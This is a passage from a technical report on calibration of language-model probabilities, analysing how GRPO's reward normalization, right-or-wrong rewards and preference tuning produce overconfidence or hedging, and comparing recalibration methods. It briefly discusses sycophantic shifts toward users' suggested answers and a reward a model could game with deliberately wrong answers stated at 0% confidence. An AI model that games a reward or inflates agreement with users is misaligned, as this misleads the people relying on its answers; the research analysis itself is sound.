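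In practice, the range of wordings often narrows too. According to Dymetman, this happens because a real network can't reach the ideal mixture, and when the KL penalty is weak, a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. In a toy example with three correct outputs, one candidate model keeps the base model's proportions among them but is wrong 7% of the time. Another gives one output 88% of the probability and is wrong 2% of the time. With a weak enough penalty, the second scores better on the training objective. This narrowing raises the token probability of a particular response but not sampled confidence, which already pools responses with the same meaning.

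### A step-shaped curve from a proper reward

If the scoring-rule hypothesis is right, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with a proper score should bring the curve back to the diagonal. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They asked models for the probability of a yes/no event and rewarded them with the log score, but training with GRPO still produced a step-shaped curve.

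The cause is how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, the numbers that determine how much more or less likely each response becomes. The algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Bereket and Leskovec compared it with PPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), a simpler method that also compares responses. For a response with reward r, the advantages are

GRPO: (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

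RLOO: r − mean of the other responses

PPO: r − a learned prediction of the reward

Only GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group give 70% while the other half give 90%. The table shows how much better or worse the 90% responses do.

| 90% compared with 70% | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
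| Difference in log score | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| Difference after GRPO's division | +2 | −2 | +0.80 |

Under the log score, an honest report of 70% beats a report of 90% because the higher report's extra penalty on a miss is more than four times its extra gain on a hit. The division makes the gain and the penalty equal, so the better report then depends only on which outcome is more common. As a result, 90% beats 70%, and 99% would beat 90%. For events with less than a 50% chance, the same arithmetic favours reports near 0%.

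Real groups contain many different reports, so the effect is less absolute. Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula in which GRPO divides the part of the advantage that comes from hits by σ₁ and the part that comes from misses by σ₀, the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. While the reports are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division does no harm. Once the reports gather above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, which weakens the penalty for misses. More extreme reports widen the difference and weaken the penalty further. Training can therefore move the reports toward the true probability at first and then past it.

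The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, it used a table of adjustable probabilities for reporting each whole percentage from 1% to 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing one gene in a cell would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes, and the outcomes came from laboratory data.

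| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, artificial | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In the artificial test, GRPO's reports ended at 1% for every category with a rate below 50% and at 99% for every category above it. With rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, these reports give an ECE of 0.24, almost exactly the measured value. The AUROC fell because categories with rates of 55% and 95% got the same report. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four algorithms because it depends only on whether a report is above or below 50%.

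The experiment is very clean because it removes one division and keeps the reward, data and model fixed. However, the gene result shows an end state that a careful developer might avoid. GRPO's reward on validation data began to drop early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late checkpoint to see where the predictions would settle.

### Separating the reward from the algorithm

Removing the division doesn't fix the overconfidence caused by a right-or-wrong reward. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with that reward but without the division or the KL penalty. As accuracy rose, the model became steadily worse at giving higher average token probabilities to right responses than to wrong ones for the same question. This result and the earlier ones cover all four combinations.

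| Reward | GRPO with the division | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Mean confidence rises from 0.88 to above 0.98 (Ma and colleagues) | Confidence ranks right and wrong responses less well (Wang and colleagues) |
| Log score | Step-shaped curve, ECE of 0.24 and 0.29 (Bereket and Leskovec) | Close to the diagonal, ECE of 0.002 and 0.036 (same experiments) |

The four results use different models and different kinds of confidence, so their sizes aren't comparable. But they show that "reinforcement learning causes overconfidence" is too coarse a diagnosis. Models trained with PPO stayed calibrated when the reward was the log score, but became overconfident in Leng and colleagues' experiments, where the reward came from an ordinary reward model.

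A curve alone may not show which cause produced it. If an analyst plots only the favoured answer, the artificial GRPO model becomes a single point at 99% confidence and about 75% accuracy. Damani and colleagues' model, trained with a right-or-wrong reward, is a single point at 100% confidence and 63% accuracy. A description of the training, including the reward and the advantage formula, is more useful here than a finer plot.

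Wang and colleagues explain the poorer ranking by arguing that GRPO in effect maximizes the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses. Widening an already large gap counts as much as correcting a pair in the wrong order. If one gap grows from 1 to 3 while another falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the average rises but one more pair is in the wrong order. They present this argument as a proof of why ranking deteriorates, but it shows only that the objective doesn't prevent the deterioration.

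The proposed remedy, CAPO, replaces the gap t with the penalty ln(1 + e^(−t/τ)), where τ is a constant. The penalty hardly changes once a gap is large, so training concentrates on pairs that are close or in the wrong order. On six mathematics benchmarks, CAPO improved the ranking by up to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. CAPO targets only discrimination, so these results can't show whether the calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal.

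### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (p − q)²

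As with the Brier score alone, the best report is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, while an answer honestly stated at 60% would incur an average penalty of 0.24. With the reward for correctness added, the deliberate error scores 0 and the honest answer averages 0.36. The log score would work less well in place of the Brier penalty, because a deliberate error stated at 0% would score higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

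Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer, and separately on mathematics. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which removed the cause that Bereket and Leskovec identified.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy on the same task | ECE on the same task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
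| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, the ECE roughly halved but remained high, and the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often summed to more than 100%. So a calibrated curve on the training task is poor evidence of the curve's shape on other tasks.

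RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

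Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Its accuracy over the five mathematics benchmarks was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary GRPO, which didn't require the model to state a confidence. With that requirement, GRPO's accuracy was 57.4%, so the fairer estimate of the loss from RLCR is about one point. RLCR was well behind on the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, and slightly ahead on the other three.

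They trace the loss of calibration to a conflict between objectives. They prove that if a model is overconfident and its confident responses are more often right, the training step that best raises accuracy points partly against the one that best improves calibration. But the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target and leaves out that raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 90% and wrong ones 80%. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one point and average confidence by only 0.1, so the model becomes less overconfident.

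If training lowers confidence by making confident responses rarer, it also lowers accuracy, because those responses are more often right. Teaching the model to state a lower number after the same answer avoids this problem. RLCR's reward may still slow learning on hard questions, because at a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns only 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but 0.2 at 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would even out these differences, so this step might help accuracy here, even though it harms calibration in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

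Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, separates the objectives by training the answer tokens only on correctness and the confidence tokens on a separate reward. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with RLCR's 0.139. Removing the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the ECE to 0.258, which is better evidence for separating the objectives than the proof is.

The confidence reward in DCPO, however, isn't a proper score. It equals the negative of the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the response's own correctness and the share of right responses in its group. Suppose the weights are equal, 60% of the group is right, and the model can't tell which responses are right. The target is then 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones. Stating an honest 60% leaves an average gap of 24 percentage points, while stating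 80% leaves 20, so the reward favours overconfidence. Squaring the gap would make 60% the best report.

### When stated confidence stays on a few values

RLCR's reward can teach a model about a confidence level only if the model sometimes states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model still relied on a few confidence values, but it had changed how often it used each one until its average confidence was about right. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

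The mathematics of the update explains much of this. The push on any stated value is proportional to how often the model gives it. If a model gives "95%" in 99 of 100 responses, the total push on all its values is at most 0.02, compared with up to 0.5 if its responses were split evenly between two values. The model would therefore be slow to learn to answer "40%", even if that answer would get a much higher reward.

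GRPO's division may also contribute, since the paper's formula for the advantage includes it. But the size of the effect is unknown, because Bereket and Leskovec's analysis assumes that every response in a group faces the same outcome, and under RLCR some are right and others wrong. *UCPO*, another method for rewarding uncertainty, treats biased advantages as a problem too and normalizes definite and uncertain responses separately.

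The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's correctness, scored as 100% or 0%. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, correct responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses at each target, so it covers the whole range evenly. The model learns reasoning only from the correct responses, but learns confidence from all of them. Starting from this checkpoint improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

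*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is sampling the confidence as text. Sampling adds noise, because a model that should say 70% but says 60% half the time and 80% the other half gets an extra Brier penalty of 0.01. It also hides the direction of the error, because the model learns what reward "80%" earned but not that a slightly lower number would have earned more.

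Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and has the model end its response at a point where one of them could come next. The confidence is

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This confidence, c, is computed from token probabilities without sampling and can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can therefore adjust c directly to reduce its squared distance from a target like DCPO's, while reinforcement learning keeps improving the answers. In tests on mathematics and code, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared. Stated confidence, by contrast, was spread over the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values on the models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO.

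The squared distance only weakly corrects a model that is confidently wrong. The push on the log-odds of c is proportional to 2(c − target) × c(1 − c), which is only about 0.02 when the model has 99% confidence in an answer whose target is 0. The log score would give 0.99. A model that starts this training already certain of its wrong answers may therefore take a long time to unlearn that certainty, even with a direct path for the correction.

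## Hedging and one-sided bias: where they come from

Most of the training effects described so far make a model's probabilities too extreme. Developers of forecasting systems often report probabilities that stay too close to 50% instead, and some blame training that rewards caution. They have better evidence that the forecasts are hedged than that this training is the cause.

### Forecasts that stay near 50%

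*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts yes/no events. Several copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, search the news independently, and each estimates a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements and searches again to resolve them. Finally, a fixed formula multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3, the slope from the earlier example of a hedged curve, which turns 70% into 81%.

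On questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and datasets, the correction reduced the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It would have made a calibrated forecaster's score worse, since turning a correct 70% into 81% adds about 0.013 to the expected Brier score. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the combined forecasts were too hedged. Alur and colleagues later calculated that the best multiplier for the system was 2.27. When they fitted the correction to an older set of questions instead, the score fell only to 0.1104, so the right amount of correction varies between question sets.

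They say the hedging probably comes from RLHF, but they support this with two samples of o3's reasoning rather than a comparison of a model before and after RLHF. In the first sample, the model estimated the chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It put the historical rate at about 61%, weighed some reasons for doubt and settled on 60%. The index rose, but one rise doesn't show that 60% was too low, and a forecast that repeats the historical rate is calibrated by construction.

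The second sample is more convincing. The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated a better than 99% chance of the record lasting through any given week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% explicitly as a hedge against unknown events. Some of this caution was reasonable, since the month included the Paris Olympics.

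Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, had already hypothesized that safety training causes hedging, though they illustrated this with only one example. Their system, based on GPT-4, rarely gave low probabilities. Most of its calibration error was underconfidence, with events it put near 0% happening less often than it forecast and events it put near 100% happening more often. The hedging was mild, since standard recalibration methods didn't improve the system's scores.

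Two features of the system could have produced hedging without any safety training. Each final forecast was a trimmed mean of six forecasts, three from ordinary GPT-4 and three from a fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version was trained on targets that averaged a model's forecast with the human crowd's. Halawi and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the model beat the crowd, and they chose averaged targets to prevent the overconfidence this could cause.

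### A plot of events that happened

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) report similar caution on Prophet Arena, their live benchmark of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They gave each model news articles and current market prices, then plotted its probabilities against the market's for events that happened. The models' probabilities were mostly lower, a pattern the paper calls "systematic conservatism". Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market's probability was almost 100%.

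This plot includes only events that happened, so it isn't a calibration curve. The observed frequency is 100% at every probability, and even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 80% looks too low. Comparing the model with the market doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the market gives 50 events a 90% chance and another 50 a 10% chance, while a less informed model gives all 100 a 50% chance. If 45 events in the first group and 5 in the second happen, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But on the 50 events that happened, the market's average forecast is 82% and the model's is 50%, so the model looks much too cautious.

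The models in Prophet Arena could see the market price, so they could have been at least as well informed as the market. If the prices were calibrated, the plot shows that the models failed to make full use of them. It can't show whether the models pulled their forecasts toward 50% or leaned toward "no", because both would lower the probabilities of events that happened. Forecasts for events that didn't happen would distinguish the two, because hedging raises the probabilities of unlikely events, while a lean toward "no" lowers them.

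Yang and colleagues based the conservatism plot on a sample of 100 events, but they also measured ordinary calibration on the full set of 1,367 events, which included more than 72,000 yes/no markets. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had ECEs of 0.041 to 0.043, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. The models that looked too cautious next to the market were therefore better calibrated than the market. These figures don't show the direction of the remaining error, but they make severe hedging unlikely.

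### Caution, label smoothing and averaging

RLHF would cause hedging in stated probabilities only if judges preferred moderate numbers to extreme ones. Leng and colleagues found evidence against this in two reward models, both of which scored high stated confidence more favourably, even on the worse response. But those tests concerned a model's confidence in its own answers, and judges might accept "99%" about a capital city yet dislike it about an election. A direct test would attach different probabilities to the same forecast and see which one a reward model scores highest.

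Label smoothing, which trains a model toward targets below 100%, produces a different shape. Suppose a model learns to answer "yes" or "no" with 10% smoothing, split evenly between the two words. The loss is lowest when the model gives an event with a true probability p a probability of 0.9p + 0.05. An event with a 50% chance still gets 50%, one with a 90% chance gets 86%, one with a 99% chance gets 94%, and none gets more than 95%. The curve stays close to the diagonal in the middle and departs from it mainly near the ends, whereas a slope of √3 turns 70% into 81%. Smoothing also acts on token probabilities, so it probably doesn't explain the numbers o3 writes out.

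Averaging can produce hedging even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any evidence, and two forecasters each find an independent clue that is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each correctly says 75%, so their average is also 75%. But the two clues together multiply the odds by nine, so events with both clues happen 90% of the time. On a calibration curve with log-odds axes, the average in this example has a slope of 2.

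If both forecasters had found the same clue, the event would happen 75% of the time and the average would need no correction. More generally, if n forecasters start from 50%, the average of their log-odds has a slope of n when their evidence is independent and 1 when it is identical. The right correction therefore depends on how much their information overlaps, which is hard to know in advance.

Baron and colleagues made this argument in their 2014 paper *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Their other reason is the same effect of noise that makes random forests too moderate. Satopää and colleagues proposed a similar correction that year, which forecasting researchers call extremizing. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed the multiplier √3 in a 2022 paper on combining experts' forecasts, and Alur and colleagues used it to avoid fitting a multiplier to their own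 test questions.

Their results fit this explanation well. The forecasts they corrected were averages of separate runs, and each run had done its own searches. They also tested superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and found that the best multiplier for the group's median forecast on each event was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Superforecasters are not trained with RLHF, so combining forecasts can apparently produce this much hedging without it. The system's own best multiplier was higher, at 2.27, which may point to a further cause, though its runs may just have had less information in common than the superforecasters did.

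### When the same correction makes forecasts worse

If averaging is the main cause, single forecasts should need little correction. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same researchers, comes close to testing this. The team gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and 1,587 recent ForecastBench questions. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. An appendix describes the corrected forecasts as an "ensemble mean", but 0.1517 is the score of a single run. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

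The result doesn't prove that single runs are free of hedging, because √3 may be too large. If the true slope were 1.2, events given 70% would happen 73% of the time, and changing the forecast to 81% would make it less accurate than leaving it at 70%.

Random variation between runs could also hide some hedging, because noise lowers the slope of a calibration curve. A model that hedges and is also noisy could have a slope near 1 in single runs, and averaging the runs would expose the hedging. A single run's expected Brier score is higher than that of a ten-run average by nine-tenths of the variance between runs, so the observed difference of 0.0100 implies a variance of about 0.011. A typical run was therefore 10 or 11 percentage points from the model's average forecast for the same question.

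The two studies also used different models, questions and prompts. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalize overconfidence, which might have made it more cautious. The cleanest test would be to fit a slope to single runs and to ten-run averages of the same model on the same questions. They had the forecasts needed for this, but they report the √3 correction only for single runs.

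Other tests of newer models give conflicting results on whether they hedge at all. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 prediction-market questions and found all of them overconfident, contrary to the general claim that language models hedge. Extra reasoning made GPT-5.2 worse.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found the opposite on the tournament's 104 matches. Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude were all underconfident in their top picks, with ECEs between 0.068 and 0.116. But the four models mostly picked the same teams, so their results aren't four independent tests. With 104 matches, the share of correct picks also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Favourites did better than the betting odds implied (a flat $100 bet on the favourite in every match would have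 made a profit of $1,041), so even a well-calibrated forecaster could have looked underconfident on these matches.

Another football benchmark, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaged the forecasts of seven model versions and found no consistent bias. Averaging should produce hedging when the versions have very different information, but these versions all had the same access to information, which would limit the effect. Overconfidence in the individual models could have offset any remaining hedging.

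Forecasting tournaments are a less direct source of evidence about models. In Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a series of tournaments for forecasting bots, most winners average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it at a minimum and maximum, so a bot's calibration curve reflects its developer's adjustments as well as the model. For example, a cap at 95% looks like hedging at the top of the curve because it lowers every higher forecast to 95%. The samples are also fairly small. Metaculus reports that the spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Even if all of these were yes/no questions, ten equal bins would hold about 30 each, giving a margin of error of about ±14 points for forecasts near 80%.

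The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares overall performance, and a model could reach parity on that measure while either hedging or being overconfident. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that models fine-tuned for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated.

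### Forecasts that lean toward "yes"

A lean toward "yes" raises every probability, which puts the whole calibration curve below the diagonal. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reported such a lean in 12 language models. Across 1,007 forecasts on 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament, the models' average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the events (45%) happened. In log-odds, that difference corresponds to an intercept of about −0.5.

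"Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" suggests that its models' above-50% average forecast may reflect a machine version of acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The paper reports that the average is significantly above 50%, with a t statistic of 86.2, but its mean and standard deviation give about 11 for that comparison and about 87 for a comparison with zero. A larger problem is that the 1,007 forecasts cover only 31 events, 14 of which happened. A calibrated forecaster with similar probabilities would expect about 18 to happen and would see 14 or fewer roughly one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence that the models generally lean toward high probabilities.

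The study also can't show where a lean would come from. It doesn't compare any base model with its tuned version. Each question had only one wording, so a lean toward the word "yes" would look the same as an exaggerated belief that dramatic events will happen.

### Reversing the question

Asking the question in reverse can separate these two explanations. The analyst asks "Will the bill pass?" and, in a separate conversation, "Will the bill fail to pass?" The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% and 50%, it is leaning toward "yes". In log-odds, the two answers are 0.85 and 0, and half their sum, 0.42, measures the lean. Subtracting it from the first answer gives a corrected forecast of 60%. The analyst can run this test before the outcomes are known.

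Yuan and colleagues ran this test on GPT-5.1, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write the reversed questions. The two probabilities typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100% (the square root of a mean squared error of 0.0468). Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared error to 0.0112. If the errors had been purely random, it would have fallen to a tenth of its original value, or 0.0047. The difference implies a persistent inconsistency of 8 or 9 points per pair. But squaring removes the sign, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model leaned toward "yes", toward "no", or in different directions on different questions.

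The wording also affected accuracy. A consistent forecaster gets the same Brier score on a question and its reversal, because the errors are the same size. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the reversed ones.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five tuned models for acquiescence by reversing the wording of questions. He gave them legal texts with questions in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" and a neutral choice between two options. He concluded that in English the models are biased toward answering "no", whether that answer expresses agreement or disagreement.

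His counts don't support that conclusion. To measure the bias, he compared the number of "no" answers in every form with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral form. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means choosing the first option, so that comparison uses the wrong baseline. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly is simpler. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair. The table gives the shares for the 3,394 English items.

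| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 1.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 0.98 |

Four of the models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was close to balanced. Misreading the question could explain two of the four. A model that ignored the "dis" in "disagree" and said "yes" 67% of the time to both questions would average 1.34 "yes" answers per pair without any lean toward "yes". That can't explain Mistral or Llama 3.3, because ignoring the "dis" would make them average less than one "yes" per pair. These two models seem to lean toward "yes", at least on legal texts with these wordings.

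The direction of the bias can also differ between models from one developer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on yes/no questions about science and on altered versions of them. The paper's labels imply that "yes" was right for the originals and "no" for the altered versions. If so, GPT-4o said "yes" to 19% of the originals and 23% of the altered questions, while GPT-5.4 said "yes" to 64% and 60%. Neither model could tell the two sets apart, so their answers mostly reflect a bias toward "no" in GPT-4o and toward "yes" in GPT-5.4. Both are post-trained OpenAI models, so post-training doesn't always push in the same direction. None of these tests includes base models, so they can't show whether the bias was already there after pretraining.

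### A preference for certain labels

Base models provide better evidence for another one-sided bias, a preference for an answer label such as "A" or "Positive". In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3, a base model, on prompts with a few solved examples. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the examples, the label of the last example, and words that are common in ordinary text. Preference optimization can't have caused this bias, because GPT-3 hadn't been trained with it.

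Part of this bias may be reasonable inference. If most of the items in a list so far have the label "Positive", the next one in ordinary text probably will too. The inference fails when the mix of labels in the prompt's examples differs from the mix in the test, and the model's predictions then shift toward the wrong base rate.

Zhao and colleagues measured the preference by replacing the text to be classified with something meaningless, such as "N/A". If the model then gives "Positive" 62% and "Negative" 38%, its preference for "Positive" is 0.49 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.49 from the log-odds of "Positive" on real questions removes the preference, provided it is the same on every question.

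Tuning can make this preference more visible without adding to it. Suppose a base model leans toward "A" by 0.5 in log-odds, so it gives "A" 62% on a question where both options are equally likely. If preference optimization doubles every log-odds, "A" rises to 73%. The slope of the calibration curve falls from 1 to 0.5, but the intercept stays at −0.5. A stronger preference for "A" on an evenly balanced question is therefore not enough to show that tuning added a new preference, like the fixed bonus δ in the earlier formula. A change in the intercept would be evidence that it had.

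This may be relevant to the instruction-tuned models that kept choosing the same option when Jang and colleagues told them to choose evenly. Tuning could have created that preference or amplified a small one from pretraining. Fitting both numbers to the base and tuned checkpoints would help show which happened.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy also shifts the curve, but the direction depends on which answer the user suggests, because the model raises its probability for that answer. On a curve for a fixed event such as "the answer is A", a suggestion of A raises the probability and a suggestion of B lowers it. These shifts can cancel on average and look like random error, which flattens the curve. To see sycophancy as a consistent shift, the analyst has to plot the model's probability that the user's suggested answer is right.

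Some shift toward the user's answer is justified, because users' suggestions are evidence about which answer is right. Suppose users suggest the right answer to two-option questions 60% of the time, regardless of how hard the model finds them. A calibrated model should then add 0.41 to the log-odds of the suggested answer. If it adds 1.5, it assigns 82% to the user's answer on a question it would otherwise put at 50/50, instead of 60%. The calibration curve for suggested answers then has an intercept of about −1.1, which measures only the shift beyond the justified 0.41.

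Schoenegger and colleagues found that deference can improve a model's forecasts. When they showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast, both models moved toward it. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Simply averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd's was slightly more accurate than showing the models the crowd's forecast. A researcher who counts every move toward another person's opinion as sycophancy would record these improvements as errors.

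The tendency to agree seems to start before preference optimization. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views, even without RLHF, and that RLHF didn't remove the tendency. A base model could learn this from dialogue in its training text, where people often talk to others who share their opinions.

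Preference optimization could strengthen a model's bias toward answers the user suggests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that human raters are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. A reward model trained on those choices would score agreement higher, much as tuned models give extra confidence to answers in the assistant's turn. The size of the effect on calibration is less clear. When Sahoo tried to train Qwen3-8B to agree with users, the ECE of its token probabilities barely changed, but the calibration curve didn't separate answers a user had suggested from the rest. Fitting an intercept to the suggested answers alone at each checkpoint would measure the effect directly.

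## Choosing a recalibration method that fits the distortion

The slope and intercept that describe a distortion can also correct it. If events that a model puts at 90% happen 75% of the time, a user can read its next "90%" as 75%. A recalibration map makes this kind of correction for every probability. An analyst fits the map on labelled answers after training, without changing the model. The map has to match the shape of the curve, whatever produced it. If training doubled the log-odds, halving them works equally well whether the cause was overfitting or preference optimization. The cause matters later, when the questions or the model change.

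### Temperature scaling

The simplest map has a single number, the temperature T. It divides the raw score of every option by T, which for K options with probabilities p₁ to p_K gives

corrected p_k = p_k^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this requires only the probabilities, so it also works when a developer doesn't reveal the raw scores.

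With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, so a curve with a slope of 0.5 needs a T of 2. This changes a stated 90% to 75% and a stated 99% to 91%, which match how often those events happen on that curve. A hedged curve with a slope of √3 needs a T of 0.58.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recommended temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, after studying image classifiers. During one stretch of training, a 110-layer network's error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss got worse. The network was choosing better answers but becoming overconfident. Temperature scaling can correct that overconfidence by adjusting a single number, without changing any answer.

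The analyst chooses the temperature T that gives the labelled answers the best log score. Mattei and Loureiro prove that at this temperature the average log loss equals the model's average entropy, a condition Cao and colleagues call entropy calibration. These averages can match while errors in opposite directions remain, which is why a temperature can't repair a one-sided bias.

Temperature scaling barely helps the earlier model that overrates "yes", with an intercept of −0.5. Half its forecasts are at 80%, where events happen 71% of the time, and half are at 20%, where they happen 13% of the time. Its favoured answer is right 79% of the time, so the best temperature is only 1.05. This moves the forecasts to 79% and 21%, and the gaps between forecast and actual rates change from 9 and 7 points to 8 and 8. An uneven mix of forecasts can make some of them worse. If nine-tenths were at 80%,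 the best temperature would be 1.42, which would raise the 20% forecasts to 27%, twice the actual rate.

Another risk with a small calibration set is that the model may get every labelled answer right. The log score is then best at a temperature of zero, which turns every forecast into certainty. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 20 out of 20 right about one time in eight. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, but that also prevents the map from correcting a hedged curve.

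### Shifts, uneven ends and steps

Platt scaling adds an intercept:

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

This method corrects probabilities with the same line used throughout this report to describe distortions. For the model that overrates "yes", a is about 1 and b is −0.5, so 80% becomes 71% and 20% becomes 13%. A "yes" at 55% becomes 43%, which changes the model's answer to "no". Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear map of this kind that never changes a model's top choice. They present keeping the top choice as an advantage, but changing it is an improvement here, because events the model rates at 55% happen less than half the time.

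Estimating the intercept also takes enough data. Suppose half the forecasts are at 80% and half at 20%, and the true slope is 0.5. With 100 labelled answers, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.30 for the slope and ±0.42 for the intercept, so an intercept shift of 0.5 is barely detectable. With 1,000 answers, the margins are about ±0.10 and ±0.13.

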